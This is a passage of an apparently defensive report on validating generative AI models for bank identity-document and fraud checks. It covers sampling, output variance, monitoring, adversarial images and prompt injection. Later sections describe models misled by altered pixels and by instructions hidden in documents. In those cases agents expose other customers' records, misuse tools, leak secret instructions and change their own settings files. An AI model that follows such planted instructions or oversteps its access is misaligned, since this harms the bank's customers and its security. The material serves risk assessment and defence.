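Refused applicants raise a different problem, because many of them go away and the bank may never learn whether they were honest. If the bank refused all 14,700 people the hypothetical detector flags and recorded every refusal as a fraud it had stopped, it would calculate a catch rate of 98.3%, when the true figure is 95%. The records would not show that two thirds of the refused applicants were honest. Using those records later to write a new prompt or choose reference pictures could lead the system to repeat its mistakes.

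Lenders sometimes deal with a similar problem by approving a few applicants they would normally refuse and seeing who repays. Opening accounts for people with suspect identity documents is harder to defend, because a bank has a duty to identify its customers. A safer method is to thoroughly investigate a random sample of flagged applicants, for example by asking them to visit a branch or checking the document with the authority that issued it.

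If the bank investigated 5% of the people it flagged, or 735 people, it would expect to find about 237 fraudsters. It could then estimate that between 29% and 36% of all flags were correct, and that it had caught between about 4,250 and 5,250 frauds. These estimates are precise enough to be useful, but the sample has to be random. Some people invited to a branch will not come, and the bank should not count them all as fraudsters, because an honest applicant may have opened an account elsewhere.

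The bank could also investigate a random sample of accepted applicants, but it would learn much less for the effort. About one in 3,900 of them is a fraudster, so even a sample of 10,000 would contain only two or three.

### Pictures the model may already have seen

A model can score well on a test because its training data included the test pictures, or near copies of them. With an ordinary fraud model, the validator can prevent this by testing on data from a later period than the development data. The supplier of a foundation model may not disclose what training data it used or when it collected that data. Splitting one collection of pictures in half doesn't help, because both halves may be in the training data.

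New pictures are the best defence against testing a model on images it saw in training. The bank can photograph volunteers' genuine licences and commission its own forgeries under secure conditions, then compare the model's results on these pictures with its results on an older public collection. If the model caught 99% of the forgeries in the public collection and 94% of the new ones, it might have memorised some of the public pictures. The new forgeries might also be better made, so the validator should match the two sets for quality and type of document.

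A private test set may not stay private. To test a hosted model, the bank has to send the pictures to the supplier, which might keep them and use them in training. A contract can forbid this, but the bank may be unable to confirm that the supplier complies. It could replace part of the set every few months and check whether the model does better on the older pictures than on the newer ones.

### Different answers to the same picture

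*Rethinking model validation for GenAI governance* points out that model validators have long assumed that the same inputs will produce a stable, repeatable output. A generative model usually builds its answer a word at a time, picking at random among the likely next words, so it may call a licence genuine in one run and the same licence forged in the next. Suppliers often let customers reduce the randomness, but some variation may remain.

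To measure how much the model's answers vary between runs, a validator can fix the pictures, prompt, model version and settings, then run every picture many times. Suppose the bank runs each of 300 forgeries 20 times. The model catches 285 of them every time, another 12 in 18 of the 20 runs, and the last three in only 10 of the 20. It misses 54 times in 6,000 runs, an average miss rate of 0.9%.

The average doesn't show that the model is unreliable on 15 of the 300 forgeries. How much this matters depends on how the bank uses the answers. The table assumes that each run is independent and that the observed rates are the true ones.

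| What happens | Share of forgeries accepted |
|---|---|
| The bank runs the model once | 0.9% |
| The bank runs it once, but lets a refused applicant submit the same picture twice more | 2.0% |
| The bank runs it three times and follows the majority | 0.6% |
| The bank runs it three times and flags the application unless all three answers are "genuine" | 0.1% |

The last option catches the most forgeries, but it also flags more honest people. If the model gave inconsistent results on 2% of genuine licences and flagged each of those one time in ten, a single run would flag about 2,000 of these honest applicants a year, and three runs would flag about 5,400. The bank would also pay for three times as many runs. The bank's cheapest improvement might be to limit how often an applicant can resubmit the same document.

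Repeated runs do not increase the number of forgeries tested. If the model had caught all 300 forgeries in all 20 runs, the upper bound on its miss rate for new forgeries would be 1%. A validator who counted the 6,000 results as 6,000 separate forgeries would get 0.05%, which is 20 times too low.

When the answer is a score, the validator can calculate its standard deviation across runs. Informa Connect gives the example of a system whose average score for faithfulness to its source material is 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.04 over 20 runs and a minimum acceptable score of 0.85. The average is above the minimum, but if the scores were normally distributed, about 23% of runs would fall below it, so a bank should report that share along with the average.

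Free text needs another measure, because two differently worded answers can mean the same thing. Gerhard, Gombert and colleagues use semantic entropy in *Model validation of a generative-artificial-intelligence-based avatar for customer support in banking*, according to Informa Connect. The method groups the answers to a repeated question by meaning and calculates how widely they are spread across the groups. If a share *pᵢ* of the answers falls into group *i*, the entropy is −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*. Twenty answers with the same meaning give 0. If 18 identify the typeface as the problem with a licence and two identify the portrait, the result is about 0.47. An even split gives 1.

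High entropy in a model's stated reasons can be a useful warning even when its verdict never changes. If a model always answers "forged" but cites a different feature each time, the reasons may be guesses. Low entropy is weaker evidence of reliability, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

The validator should also vary details that should not affect the result, such as how dark the table is under a photographed licence, or how the prompt is worded when its meaning stays the same. iason recommends using such tests to define an operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the bank has evidence that the system works. The bank can then send a case to a person if it falls outside that range, for example because the photograph is too dark or that type of document was not tested.

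### Monitoring after launch

A validation report describes the system at one moment, but the supplier can change the system the next day. iason reports that suppliers often update foundation models without detailed records of what they changed. A bank can sometimes pay to stay on a fixed version, but the supplier may withdraw that version at short notice. Informa Connect therefore recommends revalidation after events such as an update (announced or not), a new prompt, a new type of input or a near miss.

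The bank can detect a silent update by running the same set of pictures through the model every night. Reusing the pictures makes small changes easier to see. Suppose the model missed 50 of 1,000 forgeries last week and misses 60 this week. That gap could easily be luck if the bank had used different forgeries each week. With the same forgeries, the bank can compare individual cases and might find that the model now misses 12 it used to catch and catches two it used to miss. If the model were unchanged and each changed verdict were equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The bank should first run the unchanged version several times to learn how many verdicts normally differ from night to night.

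The nightly set reveals changes in the system but not in fraud, so the bank also has to watch real applications. Fraud is confirmed too late to give an early warning, but the bank can count flags the same day. The hypothetical bank flags about 40 applications a day, so a fall to 20 for several days would be very unlikely to be chance. Fraudsters could have gone elsewhere or found a way past the model, and the bank would need to investigate a sample of recently accepted applications urgently.

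The Bank of England warns that checking an AI model every six months may not be often enough if the model can adjust itself. The same concern applies to a model that a supplier keeps updating. The Bank of England suggests setting measurable triggers for revalidation and approving a fallback model in advance, with a kill switch for extreme cases. The bank in this example could switch back to a dedicated document checker, but it would need to keep the checker working and tested, which reduces the savings from replacing it.

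The PRA also attributes deteriorating performance to poor testing during development. That can be true, but even a well-tested fraud model may get worse because criminals change their methods in response to it.

Many proposals rely on people to catch what the tests miss. Sharma calls human review "the single most important control" for problems such as hallucination, where a model invents information. *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management* (2025) agrees that testing before launch is not enough and makes continuous monitoring the main control, but it cites psychology research to question how well people can monitor for rare events. Missed frauds are so rare that a reviewer who checked 100 accepted applications a day would see one about every 39 working days, and would have little reason to expect it. The bank could add known forgeries to the queue to keep reviewers alert and measure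 how many they catch.

Another option is to have a second language model grade the first. The grader can check every case every day, but it may have the same weaknesses as the first model. Informa Connect recommends validating the grader separately, because a change to the grader can look like a change in the system it grades.

### What the published frameworks have demonstrated

Researchers and practitioners broadly agree that banks can adapt their existing methods, but evidence that these methods find serious errors is limited. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) builds a framework on SR 11-7 and adds validation practices. *Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025) concludes that model risk management, along with ordinary software testing and monitoring, can still work for generative AI. According to iason's summary, the Turing Institute's report favours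 extending the current framework over creating a new one.

Sharma proposes six pillars of governance, based partly on NIST's framework for AI risk, and calls for continuous oversight and prompts that auditors can trace. In a pilot on 100 excerpts from public documents about financial risk, the framework reduced the hallucination rate from 14.2% to 3.1%, a drop that is very unlikely to be due to chance. This shows that controls can reduce invented statements in text, but accepting a forged licence is a different problem. The pilot used a fixed version of GPT-4 so that changes in the model would not affect the results, which was sensible in an experiment but left out the supplier updates that banks have to deal with.

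Sharma's recommendation to classify generative systems as models is also based on tests at a bank. Sharma withheld the results for confidentiality, so outsiders can't judge how many problems validation found or missed. They can't judge this at Bank of America or Goldman Sachs either. The two banks' practice shows that a large bank can put generative models through validation, but not that validation makes the models safer.

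The closest published example to a fraud decision is *Generative artificial intelligence in model risk management*, by Arun Maheshwari in the *Journal of Risk Model Validation*. It describes validating a language model that reduces the number of alerts from sanctions screening, which checks customers and payments against lists of people and organisations that banks are barred from dealing with. Maheshwari measured how much the output changed when the prompt changed, how stable the output was and how closely it agreed with human judgement. A bank could use all three measures for identity documents.

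Maheshwari reports that the model improved precision, the share of alerts that are correct. Precision matters to the staff who review alerts, but it does not count real matches that the model dismisses. A system could raise precision by closing thousands of false alerts and still close one about a sanctioned person. A validator of a licence check should therefore report the miss rate separately from precision.

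The Turing Institute's report includes two case studies from finance. One system drafts sections of credit applications for large borrowers, and the other helps staff manage client relationships. The banks' evaluation methods include expert review, tests for unsupported statements and daily grading by another language model. A person works with the credit system's drafts, and the report treats this use as low-impact. An automated licence check is riskier because nobody reviews the applicants it accepts, but its accuracy is easier to measure because each licence has a correct answer.

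Risk.net expects supervisors to eventually write separate guidance for generative AI, probably based on what banks already do, as SR 11-7 was. Guidance based on the published examples would deal mostly with invented or missing statements in text, so a bank could meet it without ever testing its model on a forged licence.

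## Altered and synthetic images

A bank that tests its model on forgeries has to decide which kind to use, because a thief can deceive an identity check in several ways. The thief can use AI to make a false licence or face, show a fake to the phone's camera, replace the camera's video with a file, or alter an image so that the bank's model misreads it. (Images that carry written commands work differently and count as planted instructions.)

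| Threat | What the attacker has to control | What reaches the bank |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made document or face | An image generator and the details to put in the picture | A picture of a document or person that doesn't exist, or an edited picture of a real one |
| Fake shown to the camera | An object in front of the lens, such as a printed card, a screen or a mask | A real photograph of a false object |
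| Camera-feed substitution | The phone's software, or the connection between the camera and the bank's software | A picture or video that the camera never took |
| Adversarial image | The pixels that reach the model, and some way to predict or observe its answers | A picture that may look ordinary to a person but that the model misreads |

Thieves can combine these methods. To get an AI-made licence to the bank, a thief might print it on a plastic card and photograph the card, or substitute the image for the camera feed. An adversarial image is harder to deliver through a camera, because printing and photographing it tends to spoil the small pixel changes it depends on.

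AI-generated documents work by looking real, so they might fool a careful person as well as a model. An adversarial image only has to fool the model, and can succeed even if a person would recognise the forgery at once.

### Official figures

Criminals already use AI-made documents against banks. FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, reported that criminals had opened accounts with identities probably made by AI, then used the accounts to launder money from other frauds. Banks often found the fakes in a second review of account-opening documents, after the first check had accepted them. FinCEN said such reports had risen since 2023 but gave no number.

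The FBI's figures on AI-enabled scams cover much more than identity checks. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses for 2025. Investment scams made up $632 million of those losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and the FBI thinks its totals could be too low. Neither agency's figures include the number of false applicants who got an account.

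Forgeries are also cheap. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, C and Ramachandra, 2026) describes a site called OnlyFake that sold fake passports and driving licences for about $15 each. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 AI-made documents. The hypothetical bank loses $4,000 on each fraudulent account, enough to buy more than 250 of these documents.

### Detecting AI-made faces and documents

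General-purpose models vary widely in how well they recognise AI-made faces. *Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, 2026) tested six models on 50 real photographs and 350 faces from seven image generators. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best, with an average accuracy of 78.8%. The other five scored between 56.8% and 69.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Accuracy depended as much on which model generated the faces as on which model tried to detect them. Average accuracy was 80.6% on faces from Flux.2 Pro but only 50.4% on faces from Google's Gemini 3. A bank that tested its model on last year's fakes could badly overestimate how well the model detects this year's. The detectors may have improved too, since two newer models overtook young adults at a similar task in July 2026.

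Invisible watermarks didn't help. Google embeds one in the images its models make, but Gemini was about 10% less accurate on faces with the watermark intact than on faces with it disrupted. A bank would need a dedicated reader to use these watermarks, and Das and colleagues warn that converting a file to another format can destroy them.

Das and colleagues ran a test on documents that was closer to a bank's own task. They used AI to edit the text and portraits on 140 identity cards, printed the cards on plastic and photographed each with four devices, producing 560 images of forgeries. They also used 136 images of genuine documents. The table shows how often each system was wrong at its normal threshold, and how many genuine documents it would refuse if the threshold let through only 10% or 1% of the forgeries. The last three rows show detectors trained on identity documents.

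| System | Forgeries accepted | Genuine documents refused | Genuine refused at 10% of forgeries accepted | Genuine refused at 1% of forgeries accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37% | 6% | 26% | 78% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 37% | 0% | 51% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 18% | 42% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 3% | 97% | 100% |
| Chen and colleagues' detector | 28% | 32% | 49% | 79% |
| DINOv2, trained further on documents | 27% | 38% | 74% | 97% |
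| EdgeDoc | 31% | 76% | 97% | 98% |

None of these systems came close to meeting both of NIST's 10% limits for document checks. At the 10% limit for forgeries, even GPT-5 would refuse about 263,000 of the hypothetical bank's 995,000 honest applicants.

The general models did at least as well as the specialised ones, but a bank shouldn't conclude that they would beat a commercial document checker. The specialised detectors in the test were public and had been trained on other collections of documents. Das and colleagues note that detectors trained on large private datasets have done much better than public ones in competitions. The general models they tested in June 2026 were also older versions. The test used only 140 different cards, so it is weak evidence about other designs.

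*DFBench* (2025) found a similar weakness in older specialised detectors, though its results are now mostly of historical interest. One detector recognised 99.9% of real images but only about 1% of edited ones, for an overall score of about 50%. The best specialised detector in the comparison scored 68%.

A newer general model made the same kind of mistake with video. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly identified more than 99% of real videos but flagged only 2.9% to 4.4% of AI-made ones. The videos showed crises rather than applicants' faces, so the rates may not apply to identity checks. The model gave similar results with three different prompts, so a validator who tested its stability only by rewording the prompt would have found nothing wrong.

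Das and colleagues found that in 200 attempts to edit text on identity documents, image generators produced correct characters in 98% of English fields, 12% of Chinese fields and 6% of Bengali fields. A program that checks whether each character is valid could catch many of these forgeries, at least until the generators improve.

### Average error and the worst case

All these tests estimate an average over a set of forgeries. An attacker looks for one image that works. Two formulas show the difference:

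*A* = E[*m*(*x*)]

*W*(ε) = E[max *m*(*x* + δ)], over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here *x* is a picture of a forgery, chosen at random from those the bank receives, and *m*(*x*) is 1 if the model accepts it and 0 if the model catches it. E means the average over all such forgeries, so *A* is the ordinary miss rate. The attacker adds δ, a list of changes to the pixel values. The largest change to any single value, ‖δ‖, can be at most ε. "Max" means the attacker picks the best permitted change for each picture, so *W*(ε) is the share of forgeries that the attacker could get accepted. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes the attacker's search in much the same way, as an attempt to make the model's error as large as possible within a limit.

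A validator estimates *A* by testing *n* forgeries and calculating (1/*n*) Σ *m*(*xᵢ*). *W* can't be lower than *A*, because the attacker can choose to change nothing, but it can reach 100% even when *A* is almost zero.

When a model catches all 3,000 test forgeries, the upper bound of 0.1% applies only to *A*, because it assumes that future forgeries are drawn at random from the same pool as the test forgeries. An attacker who searches for a working image breaks that assumption by choosing the image because the model accepts it. Testing more forgeries would tighten the bound on *A* without reducing the uncertainty about *W*.

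Suppose the model catches all 3,000 unaltered forgeries but would accept a slightly altered version of 1,800 of them. The validator would measure a miss rate of zero, but the worst-case rate with slight alterations would be 60%. If 100 of the bank's 5,000 fraudulent applicants each used such an alteration, about 60 would get through, compared with 5 a year at the validator's upper bound.

The validator can't check every possible alteration. A colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million values, each between 0 and 255. If each could change by up to 16, the number of permitted versions would have more than 4.5 million digits.

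### Attacks built on one model that work on another

An attacker who has a copy of a model can calculate which changes to an image will mislead it. A bank's supplier usually keeps its model private, but the attacker can use a freely available model to prepare the altered image, then send it to the private one. This often works because different models learn to recognise similar features.

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested this on commercial models in August 2026. They tried to make each model describe a different subject that they had chosen. They could change only the pixels of ordinary photographs, each value by at most 16 out of 255, and had no access to the models' internals. They gave each model 1,000 altered photographs and used another model, GPT-4o, to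 judge whether the descriptions matched the chosen subjects.

| Model | Success rate of the better earlier attack | Success rate of the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The GPT-5.6 models appeared fairly resistant until the researchers tried a better attack. The difference between attacks was even wider on the older GPT-5.4, where the weakest of eight succeeded once in 1,000 attempts and the strongest 672 times. A validator who had run only the weakest attack would have calculated an upper bound of about 0.5% on the success rate, which would have been correct for that attack but useless for the others. An attack's measured success rate is therefore a lower estimate of the worst case, however many images the validator tests.

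These rates do not measure how often an altered licence would pass an identity check. Getting a model to classify a forgery as genuine could be easier than getting it to identify a different subject, because the attacker only has to hide small flaws. But the bank's app may compress the picture or require the applicant to use the camera, and the applicant must also pass the face comparison. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment on a complete identity check to measure how often altered licences pass.

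How well an attack carries over also depends on which model it was built on and which model it targets. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) built altered images on one version of CLIP, an older model that links pictures with text. The images succeeded about 84% of the time against another version of CLIP, but only 32% to 50% of the time against ALBEF, which has a different design. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found that small GPT-5 models resisted such attacks better than small GPT-4.1 models, so newer versions can be more resistant. Jia and colleagues' results show that this improvement may not last once attackers have better methods.

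Jain and colleagues explain that multimodal models can be fooled partly because their image-reading components are vulnerable in the same way as ordinary image classifiers. Specialised detectors can also be fooled. A supplier that builds its detector from a popular public component may make an attack easier to prepare, because the attacker can practise on the same component.

Voice is less well studied than images and video. Of 65 works that Jain and colleagues compared in detail, 58 involved images or video and nine involved audio. A bank that uses a general model to authenticate callers would have much less published evidence to guide its tests.

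### The tests that biometrics already has

Biometric suppliers have long had to prove that their systems can resist deception. The usual test for fakes shown to a camera follows the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3. A laboratory presents fakes, such as printed photographs or masks, and counts how many the system accepts.

The NIST guidelines SP 800-63-4 (Temoshok and colleagues) require remote identity services to accept fewer than 7% of these fakes. A laboratory could support that figure with only 42 attempts: if the system rejected them all, the 95% upper bound on its acceptance rate would be just under 7%, provided the fakes were a random sample of those that attackers use. A pass therefore shows that the system stops most fakes of the kinds the laboratory made. It is weak evidence that the system would stop a new kind of mask, and no evidence that it would stop video that never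 passed through the camera.

Attackers have good reason to bypass the camera. Kévin Carta, the director of CLR Labs, explained in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* that the best systems can easily recognise a picture shown on a screen. The European standards body CEN therefore wrote a separate specification, CEN/TS 18099, for attacks that replace the camera feed. ID Tech Wire's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks* reports that suppliers previously had no common way to test for these attacks.

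SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), the Swedish edition, helps laboratories plan tests of whether a system detects substituted data and still accepts legitimate users. It leaves out fakes shown to the camera, which the ISO/IEC standard covers, and the evaluation of cryptographic parts such as secure chips. A supplier's system could therefore pass these tests and still be vulnerable to a good mask.

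The specification is also provisional. According to CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), it is valid for an initial three years, with a review after two. An international version was at its first working draft in April 2025, according to ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025).

NIST's guidelines also require an identity service to look for signs of a virtual camera, an emulated phone or a phone with its built-in restrictions removed. The service must analyse every submitted picture and video for manipulation, test its software on forged and genuine examples, and record how many forgeries the software missed. NIST sets no maximum miss rate, so a service that missed 40% of forged face videos could meet the testing requirement if it recorded that result. Assessors can now certify services against the new guidelines, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara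 updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*, so a bank should ask for the miss rates as well as the certificate.

Laboratories could run all these tests on a general model, because the tests count a system's decisions and don't depend on how it works inside. But a pass applies only to the app, model and settings tested. If a bank kept a certified camera app but replaced the face matcher behind it with a general model, the app would still block many substituted feeds. The certificate would not show how well the new model handled altered images that got through.

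A laboratory could treat adversarial images as another form of substituted data, although the published scope of CEN/TS 18099 doesn't mention them. It would need to state which attacks the tester used, how much they could change each image, how many attempts they had per image and what they knew about the model. It would also have to update the attacks regularly. Otherwise a model could pass with an attack success rate of 1 in 1,000, as GPT-5.4 would have done if tested only against the weakest attack.

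### Defences and their costs

**Capture controls** require the applicant to use a real camera on a trusted device. They make substituted video and adversarial images harder to deliver, but NIST publishes no figure for how much fraud they prevent and acknowledges in its guidelines that they can't stop every attack. They also exclude some honest people. If 0.5% of the hypothetical bank's honest applicants had a phone or webcam that failed the check, about 5,000 people a year would need another way to apply. That alternative has to be just as secure, because FinCEN warns that criminals may claim repeated technical problems or ask to switch to another method of communication.

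Limiting resubmissions would also slow an attacker who learns from the bank's answers, but it would do little against one who has already perfected the image on a public model.

**Cryptographic document chips** let a bank verify a document without judging whether it looks real. A passport's chip holds the owner's details and portrait, and a digital signature from the issuing country. Changing any of the data invalidates the signature, so an AI-made picture of a passport won't help a forger if the bank reads the chip. NIST exempts such cryptographic checks from its error limits for document images.

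Das and colleagues note that chips need a suitable reader and don't suit many remote applications, and that an attacker can relay signals from a genuine chip held somewhere else. The bank still has to compare the applicant's face with the portrait, so an attacker could still substitute the camera feed. Many driving licences have no chip, and a forger will choose one of those if the bank accepts them on equal terms. If 20% of the million applicants had no chip, giving each a five-minute manual review would take about nine full-time staff.

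**Cleaning images** before the model processes them can remove some of an attacker's changes. Jia and colleagues tried six methods on 100 altered images for each of six commercial models. Without cleaning, the attack succeeded 85.5% of the time. Ordinary JPEG compression reduced that to 80.3%, and the most effective method, which uses a trained model to restore the image, reduced it to 58.7%. Cleaning might also blur the fine print that reveals a forgery, so a bank would need to remeasure its miss rate on ordinary forgeries.

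**Ensembles** combine several models because an image that fools one may not fool the others. The difference between CLIP and ALBEF suggests that the models should have different designs. DFBench proposes combining three open models, but two of them are successive versions of InternVL and probably share weaknesses.

Using models from different suppliers may not be enough either. In Jia and colleagues' tests, the attack succeeded 61.4% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. If a bank required all three to accept an image, about 38% of such attacks would still succeed if the models' failures were unrelated, and 61% if they overlapped as much as possible. The bank would also pay for three models and flag more honest applicants. If each model wrongly flagged a different 1%, about 30,000 honest applicants a year would need a review, compared with 9,950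 for one model.

**Certified robustness** provides the upper bound that ordinary testing can't, by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the verdict on a particular picture. One method, randomised smoothing, works even if the supplier keeps the model secret. The bank adds random noise to many copies of the picture, runs the model on each and takes the majority verdict. If a share *p* of all possible noisy copies would get the same verdict, no change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(*p*) can alter the majority. Here σ is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

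The guarantee is small compared with realistic attacks. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.5, which is enough noise to hide much of a licence's fine print. If *p* is 99%, the guarantee covers changes of up to about 1.16. On a small picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the limit that Jia and colleagues used allows changes of up to about 24, which is about 21 times as large. To be 95% confident that *p* is at least 99%, the bank would need about 300 runs per picture, all with the same verdict, or 300 million runs a year for a million applications.

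The certificate guarantees only that the verdict is stable. If the model accepts a well-made forgery, the certificate proves that it will also accept slightly altered copies.

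## Instructions planted in documents and messages

Unlike an adversarial image, which makes the model misread a document, a planted instruction can work even when the model reads every word correctly, because the model treats some of those words as a command. An applicant might upload a utility bill with an extra sentence in pale type, addressed to whatever software processes it. A clerk who noticed the sentence would ignore it or become suspicious, but a multimodal model might follow it.

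### Commands and data in one stream

To check a document, the bank's software sends the model a written prompt and the applicant's picture. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack*, describe how a typical vision-language model combines the two. The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. An image encoder turns the picture into tokens as well, and another component converts them to the same form as the text. The model then joins all the tokens into one sequence and builds its answer a token at a time:

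P(*y* | *p*, *v*) = ∏ P(*yᵢ* | *y*₁, …, *yᵢ*₋₁, *p*, *v*)

Here *p* is the prompt, *v* is the picture, *y* is the answer and *yᵢ* is its *i*-th token. Every token of the answer depends on both the prompt and the picture, and nothing in the formula marks *p* as an instruction and *v* as only evidence.

Developers mark where each part of the input begins and train their models to follow the bank's prompt over any text in a document. But the model has only learned a tendency, which can fail on wording or layouts unlike its training examples. Ordinary software can strictly separate instructions from data. For example, a database can take a customer's name as a parameter, whose contents it never runs as a command. A language model has no equivalent safeguard because it has to interpret the document's words to do its job.

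A fraud scorecard doesn't follow instructions planted in its inputs. If an applicant types a sentence into the address field, the software rejects it or treats it as an odd address. The sentence can't change the points for other facts or move the threshold. An applicant who lies about how long they have had their phone number might gain 20 points, but never more than the scorecard gives for that fact, so a validator can work out the most an applicant could gain from each lie.

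### How the harm grows

The damage from a planted instruction depends on whether the bank uses the model as a reader, a judge or an agent.

| Role | What an instruction hidden in a licence could achieve | What could limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The model reports a false name or birth date | Outside records that don't match |
| Judge | The model calls a forged licence genuine | A separate check of the same applicant |
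| Agent | The model reads or changes other customers' records, or releases a payment | The permissions the bank gave the agent |

In the running example, a judge that follows a planted instruction costs the bank $4,000 for each fraudulent account. If an agent has access to the whole customer database, a planted instruction in one document could lead it to expose every customer's data.

The person who submits the document may be honest. A fraudster could send a customer a false invoice, which the customer forwards when the bank questions the payment. The customer has logged in properly, has a good payment history and believes the invoice is real, so checks on the customer would find nothing wrong.

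### A passport and a payment reference

In a March 2026 talk, the security firm TrendAI (2026) demonstrated an attack on an identity-checking pipeline it had built, in which an AI agent read passports and had access to a customer database. The researchers planted instructions in a passport, and the agent followed them and displayed other customers' records on the verification page. They also ran 2,600 automated tests across 13 models to look for instructions that worked often. The demonstration did not involve a live bank. It shows that such a pipeline can fail, but TrendAI's account of the talk gives no success rate from which to judge how often this would happen.

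The agent's permissions made the failure much worse. The agent had to check only one applicant, but it could read everyone's records. If the database had released only that applicant's record, the same instructions could not have exposed anyone else's.

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a flaw in the live AI assistant of the security firm's own business bank. (XSS, or cross-site scripting, is an attack in which a web page runs an outsider's code.) The assistant could look up a customer's transactions and add payees. An attacker could plant text in a PDF that the customer uploaded, or in the references of small payments to the customer. When the assistant repeated the text in its answer, the bank's web page ran it as code inside the customer's logged-in session. The code could then act as the customer, and only multi-factor authentication remained to stop it from emptying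 the account. The payment demonstration is weaker evidence than the PDF demonstration because the researchers repeated some of the instructions in the customer's own request.

The bank's filters blocked only some of the researchers' attempts. The flaw lay in how the page displayed the assistant's answers, and the bank at first thought users could exploit it only against themselves. Two days after it was reported, the bank fixed the problem by making the page display the answers as plain text. This removed what an attacker could gain from planted instructions, although the model was no better at recognising them. A validator who checked only whether the assistant answered questions accurately would have missed the flaw.

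### Attacks through images

*Image-based Prompt Injection* (Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4-turbo, now an old model, on photographs containing text that blended into the background. In up to 64% of attempts with the most effective setup, the model repeated the attacker's words instead of describing the picture. But the photograph was the model's only input, whereas a bank's model would also have a prompt setting its task, which would compete with the planted instruction.

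Yang and colleagues made small changes to the pixels of a picture, at most 16 out of 255, so that a model asked an ordinary question about it would instead answer a question they had chosen. The attack used no readable text, so a filter that searches documents for suspicious wording would find nothing in these pictures. They prepared the pictures on one open model and tried them on others. The attack succeeded 66% of the time on average across six open models, but only 13% to 29% of the time on the newest, Qwen2.5-VL.

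In the closest test to a bank's situation, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026, *Repeat-After-Me*) gave commercial models 100 images of documents, each with a genuine question about its contents. The attacker could add a line of text to the image but could not change the question or the system's instructions. In one set of tests, the model had access to a software tool, and the attack counted as successful only if the model used the tool with exactly the details the attacker wanted. In another, the system's instructions contained an invented person's private information and a rule against revealing it.

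| Model | Used the tool as the attacker wanted | Revealed the private information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 99% |

The attacker had up to 1,600 attempts at each document, and another language model revised the text after each round of failures. Without these revisions, texts based on earlier successful attacks made Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 misuse the tool in 6% of cases. A validator who tried only a fixed list of known attacks would therefore have found about an eighth of the failures that a persistent attacker could cause.

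The private information leaked because it was in the model's instructions. A bank can avoid this by leaving out anything the applicant isn't allowed to see, such as an investigator's notes, rather than relying on telling the model to keep it secret.

Human reviewers would be better protection with some models than with others. A person glancing at a document could easily miss text that is almost the same colour as the page. When Chen and colleagues made the added text this faint, the attack never worked on Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, but it still worked 77% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

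The researchers also attacked a simulated chat agent whose instructions warned it not to trust outside messages. Typed messages alone never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded 32% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Combining a typed message with an image raised those rates to 90% and 100%, respectively. In these attacks the agent changed its own settings files, so the effects could last into later sessions. A bank that tested its chat box and its upload button separately could pass both tests and still be vulnerable to the combined attack.

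### Success rates in system cards

Developers have since released models that resist planted instructions better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety and abilities, says that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of test attacks that planted instructions in outside material, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such figures are shares of test attacks, not the probability of a breach in real use.

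The security firm Gray Swan tested the same two models with 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions. OpenAI reports an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against GPT-6 Astra, and a 27.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 2.0% after 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test, according to The Decoder, and no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios where it controlled a web browser. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Mythos 5.1 calls it the company's most robust model to date on an external test of planted instructions.

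Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a good result, but even if future attacks resemble those in the test, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 2.3%. The rate also depends heavily on the environment in which the model operates. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. Gray Swan's test covered coding, computer use and software tools. A bank can use these results to choose which models to try, but it still has to measure the attack success rate on its own document check.

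### Repeated attempts

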